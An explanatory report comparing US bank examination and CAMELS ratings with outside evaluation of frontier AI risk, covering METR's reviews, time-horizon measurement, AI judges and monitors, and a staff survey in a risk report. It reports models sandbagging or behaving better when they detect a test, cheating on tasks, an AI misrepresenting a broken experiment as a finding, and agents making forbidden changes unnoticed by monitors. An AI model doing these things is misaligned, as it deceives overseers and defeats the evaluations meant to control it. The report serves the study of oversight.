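# Can supervisors make credible qualitative judgments about frontier AI risk?

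## Examiner ratings and who judges frontier AI risk today

In bank supervision, a public authority continually inspects and judges banks. In the United States, government examiners read a bank's files, question its managers and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rating depends partly on figures and partly on the examiner's discretion, meaning judgment that no rule or figure determines.

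Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, have no such examiner. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing outside safety evaluators permanently inside these companies. He named bank supervision as the precedent, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the US broadcaster CNBC. Like bank regulators since the nineteenth century, these evaluators would have to ask the public to trust an outsider's judgment of a risk that nobody can measure directly. This problem is probably worse for AI, because the science of testing models is still immature.

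### What supervision adds to rules

A pollution inspector can measure what leaves a chimney and compare it with the legal limit, but nobody can do that with a bank's chance of failing. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, the legal scholar Daniel Tarullo points out that regulators could not monitor a rule capping each bank's risk of failure at, say, 1%, because they cannot observe that risk. They therefore regulate things they can observe, mainly capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (the bank's ability to pay what it owes on time).

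Banks can satisfy these surrogates and still grow riskier. Early international capital rules required banks to hold capital against credit lines longer than one year but not against shorter ones, so banks began writing lines that ran for just under a year. These lines complied with the rules but left the banks with more risk than the drafters had assumed. Regulators later closed that gap. Tarullo now hears of banks that offer formally "uncommitted" lines while privately assuring customers that they will honour them. Banks do not report such lines to regulators, so only someone inside the bank is likely to notice them.

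Supervision differs from rule enforcement because an examiner can object to a practice that no rule forbids. Enforcement can also involve working on site. A workplace-safety inspector walks the premises looking for breaches of a written rule, and Tarullo puts checking loan files against the capital rules in the same category. Three large US banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, failed in the spring of 2023. With one possible exception, they appear to have complied with the applicable requirements for most of the preceding period. Nearly everyone blamed the supervisors anyway, which makes sense only if supervisors owe the public more than enforcement.

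Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, and a bank that took no risk could not lend. In the 1960s, when there were few detailed rules, examiners in effect settled the trade-off between lending and safety themselves, one bank at a time. The first binding capital regulation came in 1985. Tarullo proposes that supervisors now protect the trade-off written into the rules and not quietly demand more safety than the rules require. An examiner of frontier AI would be closer to the position of the 1960s examiners, with few binding numerical requirements to enforce and much of the trade-off left to judgment.

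### From the document request to the rating

The FDIC's *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025) describes how the agency, which insures US bank deposits, prepares to examine a bank. An official telephones the bank at least 90 days before the planned start. Six to eight weeks ahead, the examiner-in-charge talks with managers about the bank's business and main risks to decide the examination's scope and which documents to request. These typically include policies, audit reports, the strategic plan, board minutes, financial data and loan records. The team reads as much as it can away from the bank.

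Examiners meet senior managers on the first day, and early in the visit they ask what the bank has done about the criticisms in the last examination. They have a right of access to all records and employees. They test individual transactions, and in the loan review they discuss weak loans with managers and classify them as substandard, doubtful or loss. How much they test depends on how well the bank seems to manage its risks. Once a sample has confirmed that the bank's controls work, examiners may rely on its internal reports for the rest. They therefore exercise discretion well before they assign a rating, since an examiner who trusts the controls will see less of the raw evidence.

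The examiner-in-charge normally tells managers about major findings before the final meeting, so that they can supply missing information. Near the end of the examination, the examiner discusses the proposed ratings with them and explains the reasons. These ratings are tentative until a regional director or a delegate approves them. If a proposed rating is 3 or worse, the examiner generally consults the regional office before telling the bank. By default, a bank must have a full examination at least once every 12 months. Banks with less than $3 billion in assets can go 18 months between examinations if they are well capitalised, well rated and free of enforcement orders. At larger or riskier banks, the examination runs through the year.

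A bank learns its rating but, except in very limited circumstances, may not disclose it without its regulator's written consent. Tarullo notes that the public usually sees the process only after a bank has failed.

The rating system is called CAMELS, after its six components. The Federal Reserve's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996) contains the version still in use and model pages for the examiner's report. Those pages show which parts of the report use standard ratios and which rely on the examiner's written assessment.

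| Component | What the examiner assesses | Ratios on the 1996 report page |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | Whether capital is sufficient for the bank's risks | Four, including capital against risk-weighted assets |
| Asset quality | The risk of loss on loans and investments, and how well the bank controls it | Three, including overdue loans against all loans |
| Management | Whether the board and managers identify, measure, monitor and control risk | None |
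| Earnings | The level, trend and quality of profits | Two, including net income against average assets |
| Liquidity | Whether the bank can meet its obligations without undue cost | None |
| Sensitivity to market risk | Exposure to changes in interest rates, exchange rates and prices | None |

The split is less clean than the table suggests. Examiners also have figures on liquidity and interest-rate exposure, although the page has no standard place for them. Some of the ratios also depend on judgment. Two of the three asset-quality ratios count assets that the examiners themselves have classified as weak. An examiner may also give a bank a 3 for capital even though it exceeds every legal minimum, if its risks seem to call for more.

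Each bank also receives a composite rating on the same scale. A 1 means the bank is sound in every respect, and a 2 means it is fundamentally sound. At 3 the bank has weaknesses but appears unlikely to fail, at 4 failure is a distinct possibility, and at 5 it is highly probable. The composite is not an average of the six components. Examiners may weight some more heavily than others depending on the bank, and under the current text they should give management "special consideration". In a May 2026 Federal Register notice, the council that coordinates US bank examination standards reported an analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025. The analysis suggested that management, the component with no ratios, had been the most influential, particularly in recent years. The council has proposed deleting the "special consideration" wording.

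### Who judges frontier AI risk now

Most judgments about frontier AI risk begin with the developer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what developers' published policies share. Developers set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could enable severe or catastrophic harm, and commit to testing whether their models are getting close. As a model approaches a threshold, they promise tighter security for its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and stronger safeguards on its use. They set conditions for halting development as well. Some developers also publish a risk report, a written argument with evidence about how much risk their models pose. The weakness of this arrangement is that the same company sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

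Independent evaluators check some of this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot assessed risks from AI agents that the companies use internally, including the risk that agents might start running outside the company's control. METR also reviews developers' own reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is a qualitative judgment much like an examiner's, but METR gives it in prose, without a grade on a common scale.

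Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals nobody intended. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify each of a developer's specific safety claims. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues observe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. That began to change in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies.

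Governments test advanced AI models through AI safety institutes. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They report what they find about particular capabilities and safeguards. Their job is narrower than that of a bank examiner, who judges the whole firm, including the people running it.

As of December 2026, no public authority gives frontier developers a rating comparable to CAMELS. US states have passed laws, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison covering the period to June 2026, found that the stricter bills had stalled while modest ones that mirror industry practice had passed. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers but does not grade them. In Congress, under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Trahan, licensed outside bodies would assess whether a very large developer's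 safety framework, governance and risk controls are adequate. That would come closer to an examination, but neither it nor any competing bill is law.

The closest thing to a public grade comes from a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of experts graded companies in six domains on the American school scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth zero. Anthropic ranked first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Like a supervisory rating, the index has component grades and an overall grade. But its graders have no legal right to see a company's files, and a company that fails faces no consequences.

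Evaluators with inside access lack power too. Julie Andersen Hill, a law dean at the University of Wyoming who specialises in bank regulation, compared them with bank supervisors in the CNBC interview that 凤凰网 summarised. Bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force changes in management and, in extreme cases, close it. The evaluators in Amodei's plan could investigate and report, but they could not stop a company from training or releasing a model.

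### What makes a rating credible

A credible rating has to pass three tests, and it can pass one while failing the others. Different raters should give the same case the same rating (reliability), the ratings should track the risk they are meant to measure (validity), and the rater should have no stake in the answer (independence).

Reliability means agreement beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two examiners rate banks at random, each giving a 2 to 80% of them and a 3 to the rest. They will agree on 68% of banks (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) without having looked at any of them. If two real examiners give 2s and 3s in the same proportions and agree on 70% of banks, they have done barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. In this example, kappa is (0.70 − 0.68) / (1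 − 0.68), or about 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

Validity is harder to establish, because ratings must be compared with actual outcomes. For banks, the outcome is failure. If banks rated 4 and 5 fail much more often than banks rated 1 and 2, the ratings track real risk. No frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe that would allow a similar check, so a rating of "low risk" can stand for years without anyone learning whether it was right.

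Errors in ratings can be noise or bias. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. Suppose a bank deserves a 3, and five examiners give it 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Their average is correct, but the bank's rating depends on which examiner it gets. Bias is error that runs in one direction. If all five examiners give the bank a 2, there is no noise, but they are all too lenient by one point.

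The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which measures noise. This is 0 + 0.4 in the noisy case and 1 + 0 in the lenient case. Averaging over more examiners reduces noise but not shared bias. AI evaluators could share a bias because they often use similar tests. A model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, could behave better in all of them, so five evaluators might agree perfectly and all underestimate its risk.

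Independence is about the rater's interests. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, states that frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. Conditions like these remove obvious motives for leniency, but an evaluator with no conflicts of interest may still be wrong.

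The first argument for discretion is that fixed tests quickly go out of date. Banks adapted to fixed rules by writing credit lines of just under a year, and AI changes faster than bank lending does. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the systems are outpacing the methods for evaluating them. A written test also misses soft information, which an examiner can observe but cannot easily reduce to a verifiable figure. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples that cannot be learned from a finished model's score. One is whether a company's monitoring covers every place it runs its models, and the other is how the company responds when a model does something worrying. Banking offers some evidence that examiners pick up this sort of information. The notice in the Federal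 Register cites research in which supervisory ratings predicted bank failures better than balance-sheet figures alone did. This supports examiner judgment, though banking also has a long record of failures to learn from.

Nobody has yet shown that examiners can judge AI risk well, and their record in banking is mixed. Tarullo thinks supervision is prone to periodic, significant failures even under leaders who believe in it, partly because senior officials find it hard to monitor what examiners do. Tighter control, the natural remedy, can discourage the judgment that justifies having examiners. Discretion also allows unequal treatment. A poor CAMELS rating raises a bank's deposit insurance premiums, so two similar banks with different examiners can end up paying different amounts. Examiners can also be captured, meaning that their judgment bends toward the interests of the inspected firm or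 another interested party. Hill notes that after a crisis critics often accuse bank supervisors of having grown too close to the banks. In AI, some critics already object that developers choose their own evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others attack certain evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which worry about AI catastrophe is common. These critics would presumably expect those evaluators to err toward alarm.

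## The evidence an AI examiner can inspect

A bank examiner starts with figures that accounting rules define, whereas an AI examiner starts mostly with test scores, which are several steps away from a claim about risk. At each step the examiner can measure some things and has to judge others. Automated AI research and development (AI R&D) is a good example because evaluators looked at it closely in autumn 2026. The worry is that a company whose models do most of its research could produce stronger models faster than people can test and secure them.

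### From a test score to a claim about risk

The evaluator begins by choosing tasks. METR mostly uses problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and rates their difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to solve them. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Such tasks can be scored consistently, but they leave out much of what researchers do, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. An examiner therefore has to judge how much of AI research the tasks cover. METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and it has found that models do substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

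Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and effort to bring out the most a model can do. METR connects the model to a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. It tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then it runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. An examiner can count the runs, but has to judge whether prompts or tools that METR did not think of would have raised the score.

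METR reports the score as a time horizon, the length of task on which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. If h is the time horizon, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With h = 12 and β = 1, a model would have an 80% chance on a 3-hour task and a 20% chance on a 48-hour one. The formula is mechanical, but some of the data depend on judgment because models sometimes cheat, and METR's reviewers look at suspicious runs and decide whether to rescore them. Some bank ratios also combine calculation and judgment.

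To judge danger from a time horizon, an examiner also needs a threat scenario, which describes how the capability would lead to harm, and usually a capability threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold for AI R&D in Anthropic's published safety policy. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. AI automation, and not just extra computing power, must also be a plausible cause.

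METR investigated this from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic had said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed it.

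More testing would narrow the interval, but it would not settle whether AI was already speeding up research during METR's comparison period. If it was, the period is a poor baseline and the true acceleration is larger. It is also unclear whether "twice as fast" has a definite meaning on the scales in use. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Mowshowitz's summary expresses the doubling at Anthropic on a different scale, which combines many benchmarks, but someone still has to judge whether equal steps on that scale are equal amounts of progress.

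The examiner then turns to safeguards, which for AI R&D include human review of the code that models write and automated monitors that watch AI agents at work. Testers can plant harmful actions and count how many a monitor catches, but they have to judge whether the planted actions resemble real ones. In late 2025 METR was still developing ways to measure how well such monitors work, according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025).

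The examiner wants to rate the risk that remains after the safeguards, but has very little to measure. Suppose a company's agents take a million consequential actions a year, and its monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions that testers plant. If one action in a million is harmful and the monitor does equally well on real cases, it will miss one harmful action every ten years. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches only half of the real cases, it will miss 50 a year. The test result is the same in both cases. The 500-fold difference comes from how often agents take harmful actions and how many of the real cases the monitor catches, and nobody has measured either. Even with those numbers, the examiner would have to judge how much damage one missed action could do.

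### Why the scores are weak evidence

Many tests have become too easy. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how models explore unfamiliar environments, and 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench. OpenAI describes these results as the most the tests can measure. A score at the ceiling shows that a model can do at least the tasks in the test. But an examiner usually needs evidence of what a model cannot do before calling it low-risk, and such a score provides none.

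METR had already run into this problem by May 2026, when it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR also knew least about the difficulty of its long tasks. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest.

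The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 12 hours could then be about 5 or about 28. An examiner can therefore say with some confidence that models are improving quickly, but with much less confidence whether a particular model has reached a given level, which is what safety thresholds usually require.

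Harder tests would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

METR did build harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. At that pace, a model's horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so a test suite with tasks well beyond models' abilities at one annual examination can be useless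 by the next.

Poor elicitation causes the opposite error, because it makes a model look weaker than it is. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a particularly powerful harness (the tools and software around a model), but 63% with the benchmark's standard harness, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Forlini also found that OpenAI had changed the ExploitBench score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then considered changing it back, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. A risk examiner would want the higher score, even though the lower one makes sense in a product announcement, because the company's own staff, or someone who stole the model, might be able to use settings that customers cannot.

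A company also has an incentive to elicit a model's capabilities thoroughly when advertising it, but to stop early when a high score would trigger costly safeguards. An examiner who sees only the final score cannot tell how thorough the elicitation was.

Evaluation awareness can lead a model to behave better than usual in a safety test, or to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities. Evaluators can look for signs of it in the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. This evidence is useful, but it depends on the model writing down what influenced its behaviour.

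### Two ways of grading the same work

Scoring methods can conflict even when everyone agrees on what the model did. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared several methods on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated airline and retail customers. Two OpenAI models worked through 90 tasks three times each under four sets of safeguards, for a total of 2,160 episodes. Im graded every episode with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final state of the customer database and the agent's actions against an answer key, and also had another model read the transcript and pass or fail it. Companies that use such agents often rely on the second method because they have no answer key.

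The AI judge and the benchmark's scoring agreed on 56.2% of episodes. The judge passed about 96% of all episodes. Chance alone would have produced 53% agreement, given how often each method passed an episode, so Im's counts imply a kappa of only about 0.07. The judge was still consistent with itself, giving the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded an episode twice. It erred towards leniency, passing 929 of the 1,007 episodes that failed under the benchmark's scoring.

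To find out which method was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand without seeing the automated grades. In 11 of them, the agent had made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The AI judge passed all 11, even when Im gave it the policy document. The strongest judge in the study passed 6, and when given the document it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes. The benchmark's scoring caught all 11, as did a simple rule that checked only whether the database had changed when it should not have. The AI judge was mostly grading the conversation, which can be pleasant even when the agent wrongly grants a cancellation.

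The agents were models from April 2025, much weaker than current ones, so these error rates probably do not apply to frontier systems. The two human labelers agreed only weakly on whether the agent had followed policy (kappa 0.31), even after meeting to agree on the criteria. They agreed more on whether it had handled the request correctly (kappa 0.69). The most useful finding for an examiner is that a grader's verdict depended heavily on what information it had. An examiner who relies on a company's AI monitor should ask what information the monitor receives, as well as how consistent its verdicts are.

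Im's test of safeguards supports the same conclusion. Agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of episodes without safeguards, and adding checks before each change did not significantly reduce that rate. In the cases Im traced, the summary the checks relied on had left out facts such as whether the customer had proved their identity, so the checks rejected valid requests. An examiner who only confirmed that the company had installed the checks would have missed this.

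### What expert graders notice

Since automated graders miss so much, people who know the work might grade it better. Hong (2026) tested this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch gave six models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But in the hand grading, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

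In an earlier round, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each model against the requirements they would apply to a colleague, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check for a complete report with correct arithmetic could easily have passed this work, but a researcher would recognise that the experiment was broken.

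Part of the gap may come from merging scores into one index. GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, but Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that it trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering alone. The choice of tasks also matters. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. Epoch's result is therefore weak evidence that Fable is better in general, but stronger evidence that two models with nearly equal index scores can differ a lot at a particular job and that people who do the job can see the difference.

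METR's November update included work of this kind, which matters for the AI R&D scenario because automating research requires more than solving well-defined problems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the fastest measured progress is elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily verify answers. An examiner who extrapolates from programming and mathematics scores may overestimate how close models are to running a research programme, but relying on the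 hand-graded tasks may lead to underestimating how much a lab can gain from automating the parts of research that are easy to check.

Hand grading also leaves the strongest models more room to score higher. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compared AI work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, about twice the rate of the next model, so human graders could still distinguish the two models.

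None of this establishes that experts can judge catastrophic risk. Epoch's graders do the tasks themselves, already have a standard for good work, and could inspect the finished product, whereas an AI risk examiner has to judge an event that has not happened. The Epoch result is a good reason to have experts inspect what models produce, but a much weaker reason to trust those experts' estimates of the probability of disaster.

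### What each level of access can answer

Much of what an examiner needs to know cannot be learned from the model itself. With access only to the public version, an examiner can measure how the model behaves in the examiner's own test set-up, but cannot learn whether the company is using a stronger model internally. Each further kind of access lets the examiner answer different questions.

| Access | What it can help answer | What it leaves open | Closest equivalent in a bank |
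|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | What can the released model do? | What unreleased models can do, and how the company uses them | Published accounts |
| Reasoning traces | Did the model cheat, hold back or notice the test? | Influences that the model did not write down | Records of individual transactions |
| Internal documents and data | How hard did the company try in its tests? What do its monitors cover, and what have they caught? | Whether practice matches the documents | Loan files, audit reports and board minutes |
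| Staff interviews | How do people make decisions, and what worries them? | Whether their accounts are accurate | Meetings with managers and loan officers |

When METR evaluated GPT-5, it sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about factors that could have made its results misleading, and the answers increased its confidence in the measurements. But the answers were OpenAI's own assurances, and an evaluator with access to the records behind them could have checked some of them independently.

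METR had much deeper access for its study of research acceleration at Anthropic. This gave it better evidence, but the evidence did not settle the matter, so METR still had to make a judgment. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

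Readers of that assessment had to take much of it on trust. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bank ratings are also confidential, but a senior official who can see the file has to approve them, while no public official does this for METR's assessments.

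An AI examiner has no measure as reliable as a bank's capital ratio. Regulators prescribe how to calculate that ratio, so two examiners with the same books should get the same number. Two evaluators testing the same AI model can get results as different as 63% and 99.9%. Capital is also directly related to failure, because a bank with $8 of capital for every $100 of assets can lose $8 before its debts exceed its assets. No one can say how many hours of time horizon an AI company can safely allow. Bank examiners still have to judge whether a bank's assets are worth what it claims, which is why they read loan files.

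An AI company's internal records, such as transcripts of agents at work, incident reports and the results of failed tests, are the closest thing it has to a bank's loan files. An examiner can pick a transcript, ask what the agent was supposed to do and check whether the monitor noticed a problem, much as a bank examiner picks a loan and asks whether the borrower can repay. Bank examiners, however, have seen many loans go bad and know roughly which warning signs matter. AI examiners have seen agents cheat and break rules, but they have no catastrophes to help show which of these smaller failures are warning signs.

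Bank examiners already read only a sample of loans, and AI agents produce far more text than people can read, so an AI examiner will probably need other models to choose which transcripts to read. METR's review of GPT-5 suggests that this can work. But Im's judge was lenient, so the examiner also has reason to read a random sample of the transcripts that the models didn't flag.

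## How evaluators judge a developer's risk report

Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments of its own models. Each time, it read Anthropic's material, asked for more information and decided whether it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. These reviews are the closest thing in AI to a bank examiner's judgment of a company's own account of its risks. The May 2026 review is the most useful of the three because METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the evidence Anthropic gave for it.

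### Grading a report claim by claim

The file was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in February. It covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. METR reviewed the five pages on automated R&D, where Anthropic rated the risk "very low". Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not fully automate AI research. It said that it understands AI research better than other fields and treats it as an early indicator for them. It therefore concluded that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

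METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) picks out five claims and judges each on three criteria. Adequacy of information is whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps that a little more disclosure would fill. Analytical rigor is whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic is overconfident. Agreement is whether METR itself agrees with the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere.

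METR also grades each problem it finds. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue makes a claim meaningfully less certain but does not overturn the key conclusion. A critical issue is severe enough that METR would significantly disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues in this report.

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
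|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate R&D in key fields and is not very close to doing so | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to treat the risk as low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
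| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, it will need to write fuller reports | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

METR was uncertain about the second claim because a model could be dangerous before it automates research completely. If AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, research could still speed up enormously. METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly that AI research gives early warning of automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably true but did not examine it closely because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons.

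No formula connects these ratings to the verdict. METR accepted that the risk was very low while doubting one step in Anthropic's reasoning. Bank examiners don't average their component ratings either, but they have a published description of each grade from 1 to 5. METR took the term "very low" from Anthropic, which didn't assign it a probability and wrote that it had no consensus on one.

The review was also slow compared with the pace of AI development. METR received the supporting documents on 6 March and sent Anthropic its finished review on 27 April, just over seven weeks later. By the time METR published it, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

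### What 16 employees could establish

Anthropic had tests for this capability, but Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal research suite. It scored 0.613 on another suite, above the 0.6 threshold at which Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. That threshold was based on the judgment of the suite's designer. The model fell short on a set of hard software problems, solving about 21 of 45. Because the test results conflicted, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

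Anthropic asked respondents whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven chose "unlikely", the lowest available answer, which covered any chance below 50%. Three thought a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible, according to Anthropic's technical documentation, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

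Anthropic then contacted all five who had given the more worrying answers. It had reason to, because several had also said things that seemed inconsistent with those answers, such as that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It wrote in the risk report that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

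METR learned in correspondence that this was inaccurate. One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had counted the missing answer as a negative one. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no usable answer.

Even if all 16 respondents had clearly answered "unlikely", the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low. They would have chosen that answer whether they thought the chance that the model could do the job was 40% or one in a thousand. Surveying more people would not help, because the same answer would still cover both estimates.

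The width of that range matters when estimating the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with this capability would have a 2% chance of causing one. An answer of "below 50%" then allows a risk of up to 1%, which few people would call very low when the harm includes humanity losing control of its future. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", meaning below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. Under the same assumption, an answer of "very unlikely" would mean a risk below 0.02%.

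A sample of this size can also miss what a minority of staff have noticed. If one in ten employees had seen signs that the model could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about 21% of the time (0.9^15). Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure rather than sampling at random, which probably helped, but METR wanted a larger group and more information about how long each person had used the model.

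Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers corrects errors in only one direction. If 4 of the 16 really think the model could do the job, 12 think it could not, and a quarter of each group misread the question, the first count would show 6 positive answers, 3 of them mistaken. Follow-up conversations with those 6 would remove the 3 mistakes and leave 3 positive answers. The true number is 4, but nobody would have spoken to the fourth person, who ticked "unlikely" by mistake.

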